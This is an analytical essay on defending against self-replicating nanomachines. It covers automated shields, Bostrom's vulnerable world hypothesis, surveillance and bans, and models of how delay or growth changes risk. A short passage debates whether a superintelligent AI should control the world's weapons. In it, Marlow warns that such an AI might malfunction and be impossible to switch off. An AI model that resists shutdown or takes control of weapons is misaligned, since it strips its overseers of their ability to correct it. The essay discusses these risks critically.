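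When people are too slow, a machine has to act for them, but it need not be intelligent. An airbag inflates before a driver can decide anything. Marlow (2004), in *The Superswarm Option*, tried to apply the same principle to replicators. He argued that destroying an outbreak with nuclear weapons would leave no time to check whether the alarm was real, and that a mistake would kill millions. Putting an AI in charge of the decision would create the kind of controller he feared. He proposed instead to fill the air, oceans and ground with tiny machines that attacked only hostile replicators. Each would constantly signal that it was safe, and if the signals in one area stopped, the machines around that area would attack. The system would have no central command and would not need a nonhuman intelligence.

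Marlow's proposal rests on the useful idea that a shield needs less judgement if its mistakes do little harm. But his machines would still have to recognise enemies disguised as friends and, while multiplying during a battle, avoid using people and animals as raw material. Marlow wrote that their program must not be too complex but "cannot be simple", and he admitted that nothing could stop the swarm if it went wrong on a large scale. If the shield itself has no intelligence, its designers have to exercise good judgement in advance.

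Taking people out of the decision can also be dangerous. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* describes how in 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, ignored a false computer warning that five American missiles were on their way. An automatic system might have acted on it and started a nuclear war.

Human defenders would be at the greatest disadvantage if the attacker's replicators changed during the attack, or if the attacker had held several designs in reserve. The shield might then need a new design within hours. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists designed a vaccine in a few days, but trials and manufacture took most of a year. An automatic shield without much intelligence could follow its existing rules quickly but might not be able to invent new ones. A very fast AI engineer would be most useful here, although it could still be a specialist.

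### Who could control a shield safely?

Yudkowsky gave the governance reading in a reply to Marlow on 11 January 2001. Marlow had objected that it did not seem wise to create something smarter than people and then hand it all the weapons. Yudkowsky answered that it seemed wiser than handing them to a human, because "We *know* what humans do with weapons."

Yudkowsky's fuller argument was that people have evolved to win struggles for power, so power affects how they behave. An AI would have no such history, so more power would not make it less trustworthy. Marlow replied that he had never claimed it would, only that a more powerful AI could do more damage if it was dangerous for some other reason. He listed three such reasons: armed forces might tamper with its programming, it might malfunction and be impossible to switch off, or its motives might be so unlike human ones that nobody could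 tell from one moment to the next whether it was a threat.

Marlow also asked how likely it was that military interests would seize the AI at the critical time. This question is awkward for the governance reading, because people in some institution have to build the AI. If they are too untrustworthy to own a shield, it is unclear why anyone should trust them to build the AI that would own it.

A reasonable reply is that the builders would need to behave well for only a few years, whereas the owners of a shield would have to do so indefinitely. If an institution had a 1% chance of abusing its power in any given year, it would have about a 5% chance of doing so at least once in five years and a 63% chance in a century. But people can replace a bad government or change the rules that bind it, while they might not be able to correct a mistake in an AI that already controlled the world's most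 powerful weapons. The governance reading gives a good reason to worry about human control, but it does not show that control by an AI would be safer.

Designers may also be able to make a shield safer for people to own. Drexler gave the example of a space-based missile defence that would fire only at a very large number of missiles and could not identify which side had launched them. Its owners could not use it to attack a rival or blockade space, and generals would not command it from day to day. These limits would make it easier to trust. A shield against replicators would have to make finer distinctions, but designers could limit it similarly, for instance by making its machines unable to damage living cells.

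### Shields with many owners

The Foresight Institute proposes a shield divided among many owners who do not trust one another, so that neither a government nor an AI is in sole charge. It fears that a single malicious person could destroy everything, but also that a global authority strong enough to prevent this could become the greatest danger. If one owner's machines broke the agreed rules, the others would together have enough force to stop them. The designs would be open to inspection, and all the owners would switch on their parts at the same time.

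The shield would also have to watch what people did in small laboratories, and perhaps in their homes, without giving anyone the power to spy on them. The Foresight Institute suggests using sensors that collect information in encrypted form and reveal it only when they detect something everyone has agreed to treat as dangerous. It borrows Ben Garfinkel's comparison to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives in a bag but reveals nothing else about the contents.

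William Binney, then a senior official at America's National Security Agency, attempted something similar with ThinThread, a program meant to keep information about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to connect them with a serious crime. According to Peterson and colleagues, the program ended shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its eventual successor had no such protections. ThinThread makes the technical idea more plausible, but what happened to it suggests that political support for such protections may be hard to secure.

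Divided ownership creates its own problems. If one owner used force illegally, the others would probably notice, but they might never find out if it leaked private information. The sensors could also supply false evidence. A country that finished its part first might be tempted to deploy it alone, and its rivals, fearing this, might attack before it could. Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer" to this last problem. The Foresight Institute also admits to a "great fear" that an active shield would itself amount to a permanent military takeover.

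Peterson and colleagues also argue that defence may not need a new superintelligence because civilisation already is one. They borrow a thought experiment from Mark Miller and Drexler, in which somebody passes problems through the window of a closed box and sees which ones its contents can solve. A box containing an industrial civilisation would solve far more problems than a box containing one intelligent person.

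This makes the claim that defence requires greater-than-human intelligence true, but only by changing its meaning. Yudkowsky and Bostrom meant an intelligence that could also outperform universities, companies and governments. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that large institutions are still limited by human speed on tasks they cannot divide among many people. Designing a new response to an attack already under way may be one of those tasks.

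Their more useful suggestion is to distribute advanced AI among many owners, so that different systems can check one another. Drexler had proposed this in 1986, but he also warned that a dozen spare parts are no help if they all share a fatal design error. Likewise, if every owner's shield used a copy of one program, a single mistake could disable all the shields or turn them all against people. Drexler's remedy was to have separate teams solve the same problem independently and let their programs vote. This might remove the need to trust a single ruler, human or artificial, but it would also make the shield harder to design. Someone persuaded by the design reading could therefore still think that the shield's builders would need superintelligence.

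### Would the attacker have the same help?

An AI that can design a shield can presumably also design replicators to defeat it. In the simple model above, a superintelligence shortens the interval between weapon and defence but also makes the weapon arrive sooner. If everyone can use the superintelligence, more people may be able to build a replicator during that interval, so the total danger might not fall.

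The usual answer is that the defender would have the AI first. At a million times human speed, a one-day lead would equal about 2,700 years of engineering, or much less if some of the work could not speed up. But that lead would give rivals a strong reason to steal the system or attack its owner. Drexler warned that with advanced AI, a lag of one day could be fatal. A more peaceful possibility is that greater effort by both sides would eventually favour defence, even if it did not at first, as in the models of Garfinkel and Dafoe. Powerful AI would then be useful even without a monopoly.

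A different objection is that the world may have changed before anyone can build advanced replicators. A critic of Yudkowsky's later scenarios expects nanotechnology to arrive gradually and spread widely, rather than appear suddenly in a laboratory run by an AI. People would see the danger coming and develop defences. Some might have become digital minds, which no virus could infect. This last example is not very reassuring, since a digital mind would still need computers, which a replicator might be able to consume. But the general point is a good one, because many scenarios compare a future weapon with today's defences.

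Peterson and colleagues give a reason not to rely on such adaptation. They point out that computer scientists have known most of the techniques needed to protect software from attack since the 1960s and 1970s, but the industry has not adopted them widely because this would mean rebuilding a vast amount of software on new foundations. They expect organisations to respond to a serious breach by spending more on familiar methods that do not work. The threat of a replicator might make people act more urgently than a stolen password does, but they could still know how to build a shield and fail to build it in time. They would then be short of money and political will, which a superintelligence could supply only if it had considerable influence over governments.

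### What would make superintelligence necessary?

For an adequate defence to require superintelligence, and not just benefit from it, all of the following would have to be true.

1. An adequate defence is physically possible. If the attacker wins however clever the defender is, a superintelligence cannot build a shield either.

2. People could not build the defence in time, even with sealed laboratories, automated responses and very capable specialised AI.

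3. They could not keep dangerous replicators from being built or released for long enough to finish it.

4. A superintelligence could finish it in time, and its builders could get it to do so safely.

Freitas's calculations give the first condition some support. The second and third depend on how long the defence would take and how long people could hold out, and nobody has made a serious estimate of either. The fourth is not strictly part of the meaning of "requires", but unless it holds there would be no defence.

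Bostrom's weaker claim requires only a safe superintelligence whose owners use it mainly for defence. This claim is a good reason to want a superintelligence's help, but people are doomed without that help only if the second and third conditions are true, and Yudkowsky offered the least evidence for those two.

Researchers might test part of the second condition before anyone builds an assembler. Peterson and colleagues expect that people will be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before they can make it. Teams of engineers with specialised AI could therefore design simulated replicators and shields and see which side usually won. If defenders kept losing to attackers with similar tools, the case for needing something more intelligent would be stronger. But the same contests would produce designs for dangerous replicators. Peterson and colleagues also doubt that people would use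 the time between simulation and construction well, because a country that ended it with a working design might strike first.

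## What does Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis say about such a technology?

If people cannot build a shield in time, they need another way to survive until one exists, or to manage without one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what that would take for dangerous technologies in general. Nanotechnology headed his 2002 list of sudden extinction risks, but the 2019 paper mentions it only once, in passing, so readers have to infer most of the connection from his definitions.

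### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, while grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than care.

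Bostrom's main example is the nuclear bomb, which needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, and somebody else would have made the discovery anyway. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

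The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise version is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He means the condition the world is in now, which has three features:

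- States cannot watch and stop people reliably enough to prevent every individual or small group from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- There is no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

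Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts more than a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. That is more than twice the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined.

This is still far short of extinction. Bostrom wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in how the world is governed, and thought people might reasonably accept such changes to prevent something less than extinction. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis covering only existential catastrophes. A war with factory-made weapons that killed two billion people would count as devastation, even if the survivors could rebuild. Nanotechnology could therefore make the ordinary hypothesis true without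 posing an existential risk.

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Which kind of vulnerability would nanotechnology create?

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table applies his definitions to nanotechnology, and only the type 2a entry has a direct basis in his paper.

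| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | Closest case in nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Responsible people use a technology with a hidden danger | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter" | A shield that attacks the biosphere |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb | A replicator that one person could release |
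| 2a | Powerful states have incentives to use devastating weapons | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | An arms race between states with nanofactories |
| 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Waste heat or pollution from huge numbers of nanofactories |

The more damage a single attack can do, the less easy the attack has to be for the technology to count as a type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. That might not be a type 1 vulnerability, because most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a germ in that year that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

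Like the germ, a replicator could create a type 1 vulnerability even if it remained fairly difficult to build, once nanofactories were common and somebody had published a working design.

**Type 2a.** Bostrom lists atomically precise manufacturing, along with biological weapons, swarms of killer drones and AI, as a possible source of weapons that states would have strong incentives to use. He does not explain how, but Gubrud's account of arms races and surprise attacks would fit. He also suggests that automated manufacturing might make physical resources more valuable and wars of conquest more profitable. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that advanced nanofactories could in principle use cheap raw materials. Countries might still fight over land and energy.

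Bostrom illustrates the **Type 0** vulnerability with Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists had predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, but one form of lithium in the bomb unexpectedly added to the reaction, and the explosion reached 15. If they had made a similar mistake earlier, about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, everyone would have died.

An accident counts as type 0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even without pressure from rivals. A replicator that escaped from a rushed weapons programme would therefore be type 2a. A shield is a better candidate for type 0, because all the world's governments might agree to deploy one after careful study and still miss a dangerous flaw.

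### What would make the world safe?

Bostrom considers four ways of stabilising a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals before they act, and governing states. He thinks the first two offer only limited protection. All four become harder if a technology needs no rare materials or large plants, which is how he described nanotechnology in 2002.

**Restricting technology.** Bostrom rejects a halt to all technological progress because he considers it unrealistic and, if permanent, an existential catastrophe. But he favours giving up some especially dangerous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could let a country make bomb fuel in a smaller plant.

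One of Bostrom's proposals for biology would transfer quite well to nanotechnology. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that people need not own DNA synthesisers. Governments could treat nanofactories in the same way and require the companies to check every design. But a nanofactory, unlike a DNA synthesiser, could build a copy of itself, so a single stolen machine might be enough to end the companies' monopoly.

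**Changing motives.** Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation, so he gives roughly equal probability to each power of ten. If the number needed could be anywhere from one to a million, halving the number of such people would reduce the chance of devastation by log 2 / log 1,000,000, or about five percentage points. For a range of one to a thousand, the reduction would be about ten points. If there is no shield to stop a replicator, one person is enough, so halving a group of thousands would achieve almost nothing.

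The astronomer Milan Ćirković is more hopeful. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, so governments could shrink this group by resisting totalitarianism. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel is not evidence of how large the effect is. Changing motives looks more useful against type 2a, where only a few governments may need to become less hostile to one another.

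Bostrom describes an extreme system of preventive policing that he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI examines the recordings and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

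Bostrom says that the chances of stopping an attack would depend on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from legal activities. A nanofactory would be a difficult case because a camera could show somebody switching it on, but not what it was making. The police would therefore have to monitor the machines and their designs as well as the people. Building a monitor into every nanofactory to block forbidden designs might be less intrusive than filming everyone, but it would not stop somebody who had removed the monitor or built a machine without one.

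The police would also have to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that the apocalyptic residual includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. If the police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would still get through. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but a single replicator might destroy it if there were no shield.

**Global governance.** Even perfect policing within each country would not stop governments from attacking one another. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could order states to dismantle all their nuclear weapons and then inspect as thoroughly as necessary. Dismantling weapons would achieve much less if nanofactories could replace them within days, so the inspectors would have to control the factories too.

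States have resisted much less intrusive inspections. Hughes recounts that neither the United States nor Russia would accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections of nuclear facilities in the arms-reduction treaties of the early 1990s. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its bioweapons programme after joining. Negotiators later tried to add spot inspections, but in 2001 the American government withdrew its support, partly to protect the secrets of its biotechnology companies and of its own biodefence research.

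Protection against a replicator would require both policing and governance, because each state would have to police its own people, and one state that refused could endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

### The newly built assembler

In 2002, Bostrom proposed a way to deal with such a state, using a scenario in which one laboratory has built an assembler and others are close behind. He expected the technology to soon reach hostile governments, hate groups and eventually lone individuals, one of whom would use it to destroy the biosphere.

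A state that refused the temporary controls Bostrom proposed for assemblers would first face diplomatic pressure, then threats and, as a last resort, an attack. He argued that deciding to develop assemblers without adequate regulation would itself be an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. In his view, the attackers should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation to ordinary people in the country they attacked. They could not wait for a disaster to confirm the danger, because the first one might kill everyone.

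The argument is plausible if all its assumptions hold, but a real government would have to act without knowing whether they did. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Finding out whether a small laboratory had an assembler would be even harder. The state that refused might also have nuclear weapons, and attacking it could then start the kind of war the attack was meant to prevent. A government that expected such an attack would have a strong reason to finish its own assembler quickly and in secret. A policy meant to prevent a type 1 vulnerability could therefore create a type 2a vulnerability.

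The controls Bostrom discussed in 2002 were temporary because he expected a defence to arrive. In 2019 he also considered technologies for which no adequate defence is possible. These would leave the world permanently vulnerable and permanently in need of policing and global governance. People would have to put up with emergency controls on nanotechnology for some years or decades if someone can build a reliable shield against it, and for as long as the technology existed if no one ever can.

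### Could the remedy be a catastrophe too?

A global institution strong enough to suppress nanotechnology might become the kind of permanent, oppressive world government that Bostrom feared in 2002. In 2019 he acknowledged the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which one government builds a surveillance system with good intentions and a later one abuses it.

Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent groups to give permission before the system operates, and could show officials only the information they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows how likely abuse would be. A tyranny at least leaves people alive who might overthrow it, although a system able to stop every lone attacker could probably stop a revolution too.

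One commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that critics often misread Bostrom as calling for mass surveillance. Bostrom's paper makes no overall recommendation and says only that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, which people must weigh against the dangers. But the critics have some basis for linking him to surveillance, because the paper also claims that a general defence against type 1 technologies would require worldwide surveillance in real time.

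Ćirković objects that surveillance comes too late, after somebody has invented the dangerous technology, and could even radicalise more people. He would rather have researchers map possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Nanotechnology is a good test of this, because Drexler described both the technology and its dangers decades before anyone could build it. His warning gave people time to think, but forty years later they still disagree about whether the machines are feasible, so a map of future technologies might be least reliable where people most need it.

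The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's Panopticon, but asks whether a different kind of surveillance could protect liberty as well as prevent catastrophes. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", though by "provably" he means with very strong safeguards, not with a mathematical proof. Nielsen is encouraged that most existing systems were built with little outside oversight, which suggests that easy improvements are possible. He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done relatively little harm. But he recognises that Apple does not have the power of life and death over him. An authority that had to stop a replicator within minutes might need something close to that power.

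### Can anybody test the hypothesis?

Nielsen points out that no ordinary experiment could settle whether the hypothesis is true, because it covers every technology that people might ever invent. Inventing a cheap way to kill everyone would show that a black ball exists, but not that disaster had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen thinks people can still judge how plausible the hypothesis is from what they know about fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

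The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computers. He also worried that policies designed for very unlikely extremes might turn out badly, citing the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". The lack of such data is a good reason not to build a Panopticon today, but it is weaker evidence about replicators, because data on past attacks would not show the effect of a machine that nobody has built.

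Nielsen's version of a black ball is a "recipe for ruin", a simple and immensely destructive procedure that anyone could follow and governments could hardly control. Whether a recipe exists depends on what else people have invented, as well as on the laws of physics. The design for a replicator is useless to somebody without an assembler, but might become a recipe for ruin once every workshop had a nanofactory. Defences can make a procedure less dangerous, just as fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings.

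Nielsen also argues that such recipes could exist even though none has destroyed the world by chance. Chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules, even over billions of years, while an engineer who understands the problem can search in the right place. This is his answer to the argument that any easily made form of matter able to destroy the world should have appeared long ago, and that evolution would already have produced a replicator able to consume the biosphere if one were possible. The survival of life so far is therefore some evidence against replicators that could arise by accident, but not much against those that somebody might design.

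### Responses since 2025

Recent writers have paid more attention to how quickly AI might find black balls. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that the main danger from superintelligence is the power it would give people, including the ability to create dangerous technologies more easily, and that this danger exists even if the AI stays under human control. An obedient AI could still design a replicator if its owner asked for one. Its developers could train it to refuse, but this would protect the world only if every capable AI refused. In Nielsen's view, making AI obedient could even increase the danger if it speeds up the spread of such abilities.

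*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that a burst of new technologies would greatly raise the annual risk of a global catastrophe for many years, partly because it could upset the balance of power between states. It adds that new technologies can protect people. If offensive and defensive inventions arrive together, the outcome will depend on whether governments can deploy the defences in time. Bostrom had doubts about this even at the ordinary pace of invention, because international agreements can take decades while a new vulnerability might leave only days to respond.

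Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, a talk on the risks from superintelligence and other powerful technologies, began with the Castle Bravo test. The bomb's designers were experts who had already tested other nuclear weapons, but they underestimated its yield by 9 megatons, about 600 times the explosion at Hiroshima. Their error is a reason for caution about nanotechnology too, because Freitas had no working replicator to learn from when he calculated how much warning people would have of ecophagy.

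## Would slowing nanotechnology reduce the danger?

Bill Joy rejected shields as too slow and too dangerous, and saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative. He proposed holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which would mean stopping some research as well as banning its products.

Joy's main precedent was the American government's decision, announced by President Nixon in 1969, to give up biological weapons. In his account, officials realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. The same reasoning applies to replicators, because the first working design would be by far the hardest to produce. Nobody can steal a design that a country never makes, so even a country acting alone has some reason for restraint, provided its rivals are not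 close to a design of their own.

The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, which makes the example less encouraging. Joy also described a 1946 American proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the proposal, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

Joy recognised that nanotechnology would be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Governments could keep most military nuclear work in a few national laboratories, and instruments could detect radioactivity from tests. Companies would develop nanotechnology for commercial reasons, and the more closely forbidden work resembled legitimate work, the more inspectors would have to see. Joy expected them to need something like the system for biological weapons "on an unprecedented scale", although the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. He also wanted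 scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

### Would a ban fail?

In arguing against a ban, Freitas and Merkle assume that somebody would break it and that most of the people who obeyed it would otherwise have built defences. They concede in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a completely effective ban might work in theory, but they do not think anybody could stop every group forever.

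The law professor Glenn Reynolds argues against a ban with a historical example. In 1875 Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets, and in the Second World War German missiles fell on London "rather than the other way around". The example is weak. British rockets would not have protected London, because nobody could shoot down a V-2 in flight. At most, the law deprived Britain of a weapon. Reynolds's other argument is better. He expects a ban to move research to secret government programmes and rogue states, where scientists are unaccountable and may take fewer precautions.

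Bostrom also thought in 2002 that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. He did not expect a treaty to solve the problem. A country that holds out can demand large concessions for joining, and if several countries do this, they may fail to reach a deal even though all would benefit from one. Imperfect bans can be good enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does only a little damage. With replicators, even a small violation could do great damage.

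But a ban that some laboratories evaded could still reduce the danger a great deal. Suppose that 100 laboratories can release a replicator, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one release that year is 63%. If a ban closes 95 of the laboratories, the chance falls to about 5%. The remaining five may be unusually reckless, as Reynolds feared, but each would have to become about 18 times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. If the 5% annual risk continued, disaster would be nearly certain within a century, so the ban's value would depend on what people did with the extra time.

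Freitas and Merkle also wanted legal limits. They compared nanotechnology to fireworks and explosives, which range from highway flares that anyone can buy to nuclear bombs that treaties restrict to a handful of states. They would allow safe kinds of molecular manufacturing, regulate riskier ones and ban the worst. Drexler and Phoenix agreed that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Both sides want to prohibit the omnivorous replicator, but they disagree about which earlier steps to prohibit as well. Joy would stop some of the research that leads there, while Freitas and Merkle would let nanofactories come into general use. Governments would accept Freitas and Merkle's rule more easily, because a replicator that feeds on the biosphere has almost no commercial value. But the rule would become harder to enforce as nanofactories spread, and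 it would do nothing about ordinary weapons made in them.

### What delay does to the period of vulnerability

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that delay affects differently. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a dangerous condition. Asteroids pose a state risk, because a collision is more likely by 2040 than by 2030. A step risk comes from passing through a transition and does not depend on how long the transition takes. The first atomic bomb test posed a step risk, which the physicists could not have reduced by waiting a year unless they had used the year to check their calculations.

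Switching on a worldwide shield for the first time would be a step risk. The period of vulnerability would be a state risk. If there is a chance v of catastrophe in each year of the period, and the period lasts W years, the total risk is:

1 − (1 − v)<sup>W</sup>

Suppose the defence would arrive ten years after the weapon. The table shows how several kinds of delay would change the total risk. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows v or W.

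| Policy | Years of vulnerability | Total risk if v = 1% | v = 2% | v = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, or weapon and defence delayed equally | 10 | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| Weapon delayed by five years | 5 | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Defence delayed by five years | 15 | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| All the research done at half speed | 20 | 18% | 33% | 56% |

Under this model, which Joy and his critics can both use, relinquishment helps if it delays attackers more than defenders. Freitas and Merkle expect it to delay defenders more, and so do harm, because responsible groups obey laws. However, most of the early work would probably serve both attack and defence. An attacker who depends on published research, or on equipment from responsible companies, would also have to wait if that work stopped.

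The last row shows why a pause differs from a slowdown. If everybody stops for five years and then carries on as before, the weapon and the defence both arrive five years late, so the gap between them stays the same. If everybody works at half speed, the gap doubles, and people spend twice as long in danger.

A real slowdown would probably stretch the gap less than this, because computers and laboratory instruments would go on improving. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pacing of AI, gives a formula for a field that receives a constant share of steadily growing research resources. If a milestone would have arrived after t years, a cut in the field's share moves it to:

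(1 / γ) × ln[1 + M(e<sup>γt</sup> − 1)]

Here M is the factor by which the cut slows progress at any given level of resources, and γ is the rate at which growing resources speed it up. If a weapon is 40 years away, a defence is 50 years away and γ is 5% a year, halving the rate of progress (M = 2) would move them to about 52 and 63 years from now. The weapon would arrive about 12 years late, rather than the 40 years late it would be if progress were not accelerating, and the period of vulnerability would hardly change. With these values of M and γ, the cut could not delay any milestone by more than about 14 years, however distant it was.

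Better tools could also speed up the last stages of development, leaving people less warning. Governments and hobbyists might use the delay to design products for machines that did not yet exist. Open Philanthropy mentions this "design-ahead" approach as one a secret government programme might use. Once somebody built an assembler, attackers and defenders would both have designs ready. An attacker could start with one machine, while defenders would still have to make enormous numbers of them, place them around the world and get other governments to agree. A late but sudden arrival might therefore be worse than an earlier, more gradual one.

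### What the simple model leaves out

The annual risk would probably rise as the knowledge spread and more people became able to make a replicator. If it began at 0.4% and rose by 0.4 percentage points each year, the cumulative risk would be 20% over ten years but only 6% over five. Shortening the period would then reduce the risk by more than the table suggests.

Delay could also lower v if governments used the time well. Delaying both weapon and defence by ten years would reduce the total risk from 18% to 10% if better institutions halved the annual risk to 1%. This is probably the best argument for slowing the whole field, but the record so far gives it little support. Molecular nanotechnology has progressed slowly, so the world has had more than 25 years since Joy's article to prepare. Yet no treaty deals specifically with self-replicating machines, and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice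 organisation, cites an estimate that the equivalent of one person was working full-time on nanotechnology strategy in 2022. People may prepare faster once the danger looks closer, but a delay that makes it look distant could remove their reason for preparing.

Delay also leaves people exposed for longer to other risks that molecular nanotechnology might reduce. By improving medicine, for instance, it might help people survive a pandemic. Risks that the technology would not reduce do not count against delay, since people would face them at the same rate either way. In the example above, where a ten-year delay halves v, the risks that nanotechnology would have removed must total about 1% a year to cancel the benefit. That is a very high rate for threats to human survival that one technology could remove, so this argument against delay is fairly weak if the delay improves institutions, and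 much stronger if it does not.

### Does faster growth make the world safer?

A more general argument against delay comes from economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modelled a civilisation whose annual risk of destroying itself depends on its level of technology. Some levels are more dangerous than others, and the civilisation passes through them in a fixed order. The chance that it survives indefinitely is:

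exp(−∫ δ(A) / g(A) dA)

Here δ(A) is the risk per year at technology level A, and g(A) is the speed at which the civilisation passes through that level. Because the risk is divided by the speed, moving faster reduces the risk incurred at every level. If a dangerous level carries a risk of 1% a year, spending 20 years there gives a total risk of 18%, and spending ten years gives 10%. A faster civilisation reaches the dangerous level sooner, so people alive then might think growth had made things worse, but the civilisation's total risk over the long run would be lower.

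Stopping altogether is the worst choice in this model. The risk never reaches zero, so a civilisation that stays at one level of technology forever will eventually destroy itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if they repeated the century often enough, one repetition would presumably end in catastrophe.

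The result holds only if the risk eventually falls towards zero quickly enough for survival to be possible. If it doesn't, disaster is certain at any speed. The result also depends on everything that affects the risk speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result has no bearing on speeding up some technologies and not others, so it does not show that anyone should hurry nanotechnology in particular, or that slowing it alone would be a mistake.

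They give a counterexample themselves. Suppose that safety measures improve over time, whatever happens to technology, so that the annual risk after t years is A / (1 + t)<sup>2</sup>, where A is the level of technology and grows as (1 + t)<sup>k</sup>. For any k below 1, the accumulated risk is 1 / (1 − k). The chance of survival is 26% if k is 0.25, 14% if k is 0.5, and zero if k is 1 or more. Slower growth is safer here because safety measures have improved more by the time each technology arrives. Which model fits nanotechnology depends on whether treaties and inspections would improve even if the technology did not advance.

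Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason why the danger might fall. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The risk first rises as dangerous technologies arrive and then falls as people pay to control them, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, in which the risk came from consumption. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, he thought the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. In the 2024 version, the risk depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

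A more serious problem with applying Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model to nanotechnology is that it has a single planner who chooses how much to spend on safety. Wealth might make most governments more careful, but the danger from replicators depends heavily on the least careful government or group. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post about the earlier version, pointed out that people could instead spend a larger share of their resources on safety without changing the rate of growth, which would lower the peak level of risk rather than getting past it sooner.

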